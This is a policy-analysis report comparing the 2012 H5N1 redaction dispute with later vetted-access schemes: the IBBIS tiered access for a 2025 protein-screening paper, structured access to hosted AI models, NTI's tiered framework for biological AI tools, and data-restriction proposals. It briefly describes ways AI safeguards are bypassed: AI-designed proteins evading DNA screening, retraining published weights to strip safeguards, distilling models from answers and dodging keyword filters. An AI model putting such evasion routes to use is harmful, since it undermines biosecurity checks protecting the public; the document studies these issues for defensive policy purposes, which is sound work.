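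## Do later schemes, including vetted access to AI models, avoid the problems of 2012?

Later schemes avoid some of the problems of 2012. A non-profit organisation handles requests for the sensitive data from one 2025 paper, so no government agency had to take on the job. AI developers can also let people use a model without giving them a copy, which was not possible with written laboratory methods. But someone still has to decide who qualifies, and export controls may apply to material that is shared without being published. Vetting the users of one model achieves little if another developer publishes a similar one.

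### The scheme for the 2025 protein paper

Companies that make DNA to order screen customers' orders for sequences linked to dangerous toxins and pathogens. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) reported in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* that AI tools could design versions of dangerous proteins that the screening software missed. Microsoft led the project, which began in late 2023 and stayed confidential for two years. The team held back the paper until screening companies had widely adopted a fix, then published it in Science in October 2025.

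Some of the team's data and code could still help someone get round the screening, so the team did not release them openly. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* explains how other scientists can ask for them. Applicants give their identity, affiliation and intended use to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request. The material is sorted into tiers by hazard, from low-risk summaries to the most sensitive software. Approved users sign an agreement suited to the material they requested, which includes a promise not to disclose it. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for the scheme permanently. If IBBIS closes, another trusted organisation is to take over.

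The Microsoft team's scheme is close to the written plan that the editor of Science asked the US government for in 2011. The order of events was also better, because the team designed its scheme while preparing the paper for publication, whereas the government asked for redaction in December 2011 and was still looking for a way to share the methods three months later. IBBIS also resembles the neutral third party that Paul Keim suggested after the botulinum case. Keim also wanted a fixed release date, but the scheme provides for release only once the risks subside, so someone has to judge when they have.

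The team had an easier task than the government did in 2012. It proposed the restrictions itself, so nobody had to persuade reluctant authors. Screening companies already had the fix and did not depend on the scheme for protection, whereas health laboratories in many countries wanted the H5N1 mutations to check new virus samples. Microsoft's account omits the number of requests granted or refused, so it is hard to say how well the scheme would work with the hundreds of recipients that analysts expected in 2012. Approved users receive the files themselves, so IBBIS relies on their promises to keep the material from spreading.

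Microsoft does not mention export law, but it may well apply. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) describes an unnamed small international organisation, probably IBBIS, that held the same kind of data and code and was considering a similar scheme. The organisation expected to need staff time to check each user, and possibly lawyers to draft the agreements and deal with export controls. Carter and Butchello also note that these controls can cover databases shared across borders but not made public. Publishing sensitive data may therefore still be legally simpler than sending them to one approved scientist abroad, as it was in 2012.

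Moving the host to another country would not necessarily help. The University of Bern warns its researchers that Swiss export rules can cover knowledge they email abroad or share with a visiting foreign scientist. A private host avoids one problem in the United States, because the freedom-of-information law that worried analysts of the H5N1 plan applies only to federal agencies.

### Structured access

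Shevlane (2022) proposed a different approach for AI models in *Structured Access*. He started from the weaknesses of sharing only some information. Someone who shares information cannot take it back, and recipients can pass it on. He saw a more basic problem with "how to" information, because a person who knows enough to use it for good usually knows enough to misuse it.

One of his examples closely resembles redaction. Microsoft researchers worried that their chatbot DialoGPT often produced offensive text, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to generate text. Users either could not use the chatbot or found substitute code online and had a fully working version. Participants at the 2012 WHO meeting had raised much the same objection to redacting the H5N1 papers.

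Under structured access, the developer keeps the model on its own servers and people use it through an interface. The developer can decide who gets an account, set rules for use, watch for breaches and block anyone who breaks the rules. It can also remove a capability that turns out to be dangerous. OpenAI's GPT-3, a language model from 2020, was an early case. OpenAI approved users individually and classed uses as safe, banned (such as spam) or to be judged case by case.

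These rules work only if users cannot get round them by changing or rebuilding the model. Anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers set during training, can retrain it to remove its safeguards, so structured access keeps the weights from users. A user could still train a new model on the original model's answers, so Shevlane suggested limiting how many questions each person can ask.

Critics object that vetted access gives AI companies too much power, especially since they also sell access. Shevlane replied that governments or independent bodies could set the rules. He added that publishing a model for everyone to use gives nobody a say in how others use it. In 2012 nobody had settled who had the authority to approve readers. The developer of a hosted model controls the servers, so it has that authority unless a government takes it away. A scheme can therefore start much more quickly,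 but the developer may not be a good judge of who should have access.

### How writers on AI use the H5N1 case

Shevlane does not discuss the bird flu papers. For a comparison with biology, he uses laboratories that screen orders for DNA. Two other works on AI briefly cite the H5N1 case, but neither mentions the plan to share the methods with vetted researchers.

Leins, Lau and Baldwin (*Give Me Convenience and Give Her Death*, 2020) asked who should decide whether researchers may publish ethically doubtful work on language technology. Their main example was a program that predicted prison sentences from Chinese court records. They cited Fouchier's export licence to show that such decisions can be legal as well as philosophical. They also wrote that export controls did not govern algorithms. That claim is too broad for biological AI today, since Carter and Butchello list export controls among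 the things people need to consider when they share such tools and data.

*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, discusses AI systems that plan and carry out research with little supervision. It cites the H5N1 dispute and the 1975 Asilomar conference on genetic engineering as precedents for self-regulation, which show that scientists may restrict what they share when public health is at serious risk. It recommends structured access for sensitive research, with identity checks and monitored interfaces. The H5N1 case is a poor precedent for self-regulation, because a government asked for the redaction and the journals eventually published everything.

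### Does the 2012 failure count against vetted access to AI?

The answer depends on what users receive. The table compares the H5N1 plan with the two main ways of releasing an AI model.

| | Methods withheld from a paper and sent to approved readers | Model behind an interface | Model with published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who vets users? | Nobody had agreed to in 2012 | The developer, or a platform acting for it | Nobody |
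| What law applies? | Export controls, because the methods are not public | The developer's terms of use, and possibly export controls | The licence, if there is one; US export rules generally exempt published research |
| Can the provider withdraw access? | No, once a reader has a copy | Yes | No |
| Can users pass it on? | Yes, though they may break an agreement or the law | They can pass on answers or share an account, but not the model | Yes |
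| Can outsiders recreate it? | A skilled laboratory probably can | Yes, with enough data, expertise and computing power | They can simply copy it |

Offering a model through an interface keeps users from copying the model, but not its answers. If the model gives a user a dangerous method, that text is as easy to copy as the methods the government tried to restrict in 2012, and blocking the user's account afterwards does not get it back. The developer therefore has to prevent such answers or limit them to users it trusts.

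Stopping AI models from giving harmful answers may be difficult in biology. *Know Your Scientist* (2026) argues that the usual safeguards, such as filtering keywords and screening outputs, are poorly suited to biological tools, and that users can get round keyword filters. It discusses checking the users instead, much as banks must check their customers. But someone would then have to decide which scientists count as legitimate, a question officials failed to answer in 2012.

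Outsiders may also make vetting pointless by building an equivalent model. According to Carter and Butchello, anyone with the skill and enough computing power can do this if the original model's code and training data are public. Many biological models are even easier to get. In *Risky Business*, NTI, a non-profit organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, says that most users of powerful biological models meet no safeguards, whereas the products of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have real if imperfect ones. If someone can download a comparable tool elsewhere, vetting mostly inconveniences honest users. It is more useful for a model that few others can afford to build, but even then it may only gain time, which is what Keim hoped redaction would do.

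### Who would qualify for biological AI tools

Carter and Butchello wrote their framework for NTI in January 2026, after interviewing developers, funders and other experts. They sort biological AI tools into four risk levels and set the checks on users by level. Anyone could download a tool at the lowest level, such as a model that predicts whether two proteins will interact. The highest level includes models trained on the genomes of dangerous pathogens and tested against new laboratory data on how different variants behave.

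At every level above the lowest, the checks are lighter for using a model through an interface than for downloading it, because the host can watch how people use the model. At the highest level, a user could download a model only for a specific project that required it. The developer might check the user's funding documents and contact a colleague who knew about the work. A user who wanted to use the same model through an interface would only need a good reason. The developer could confirm their identity by video call or with an official document, then look for publications or an employer with a relevant mission.

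Some AI developers already give some users more access than others. Google DeepMind lets anyone use a version of its protein structure model, AlphaFold 3, through an interface, but only academic and other non-commercial users can download the model's weights. Such rules reflect commercial interests as well as safety. In influenza research, the GISAID database gives virus sequences to people who register with an institutional email address and accept its terms. Flu scientists therefore accept some vetting, although GISAID's check is much lighter than the one the government would have needed for the H5N1 methods.

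The framework is more specific than anything officials said in 2011. A university virologist with no current public health task could qualify through publications and a reasonable explanation, and a vaccine company could qualify through its line of work. But the framework is a set of suggestions that different developers are expected to adapt.

Interviewees also saw problems that people would have recognised in 2012. Tests of legitimacy tend to favour established, well-funded institutions over newer or poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. Small developers may not have the staff to keep checking users. A shared platform could do this for them, but it would be expensive, and some foreign scientists might be unwilling to use one run by the US government. One interviewee added that some scientists might not want to identify themselves, for fear that their research interests would make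 them targets for funding cuts or intimidation.

### Restricting the data instead

A biological model learns much of what it can do from its training data, so another proposal would restrict the data. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) divides biological data into five levels. The lowest covers the vast majority of the data and carries no restrictions. The highest includes data on altered viruses that spread more easily and belong to families likely to cause human pandemics. Results like Fouchier's would probably belong there if a laboratory produced them today. Michael Imperiale, who sat on the US biosecurity board in 2012, is working with some of the paper's authors on these levels.

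They cite some evidence that withholding data limits what models can do. Developers excluded certain viral data when training two biological models, ESM3 and Evo 2, and both did worse on tasks involving viruses. But when some of the paper's authors trained Evo 2 further on viruses that infect humans, it became better at predicting their sequences and which variants of the Covid-19 virus would escape immunity. They could do this because the model's weights and the viral sequences were available. The proposal covers only new data, so sequences that are already public would remain available. Its authors also accept that they would have to revise the levels if models could learn dangerous skills from ordinary sequences alone.

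For the two highest levels, scientists would work in what the paper calls trusted research environments. An approved user sends a program to a secure computer that holds the data, and staff check the results before releasing them. Health researchers already use such systems to study patient records, for example OpenSAFELY in England, but not to train large AI models.

Such a system might have solved part of the H5N1 problem. A health laboratory in Indonesia could have submitted the sequence of a new virus and received a warning if it contained worrying mutations, without seeing the list of them. But someone could have worked out the list by submitting many sequences, and Indonesia might have objected to sending its data to a foreign computer, given its earlier complaints about sharing viruses. Scientists who wanted to repeat or extend the experiments would still have needed the methods.

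Bloomfield and colleagues also want Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board, so that the agency that pays for research does not also regulate it. Researchers would classify their data before collecting them, whereas in 2011 the review began after both teams had finished their papers. The rules would also cover privately funded scientists. Applicants would get a decision by a guaranteed deadline and could appeal a refusal. The NIH committees that control access to human genetic data can take months to decide, and applicants generally cannot appeal their refusals.

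The proposal would give the job to a named body with legal powers, which the 2012 plan never had. It does not solve the international problem, because according to the proposal, the system will work in the long run only if every country with significant biological laboratories adopts similar rules. The proposal would also lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant outbreak, so that health officials can share data quickly. H5N1 was infecting poultry and people in several countries in 2012, so this exception might have covered the data the government wanted to restrict.

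Congress would have to pass a law to create the board, though the authors suggest NIH could write interim rules. In April 2026, 14 years after the biosecurity board asked for a system to share sensitive results, EBRC (2026) was still calling for the federal government to build managed access for biological data.

### If an AI model discovers something dangerous

An AI model could also produce a secret that is more like the H5N1 methods than like a model. For example, a developer testing an unreleased model might find a mathematical weakness in the cryptography that protects the internet.

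If an AI model found an attack on a cryptographic algorithm, limiting access to the model through an interface would not help, because anyone who learned the attack could pass it on. But fewer people would need the details than in 2012, when flu laboratories needed to know the mutations. An organisation could protect itself by switching to a sound algorithm, if one existed, without learning how the attack worked. The developer could therefore keep the method secret while others switched, though someone else might find the same weakness before they finished.
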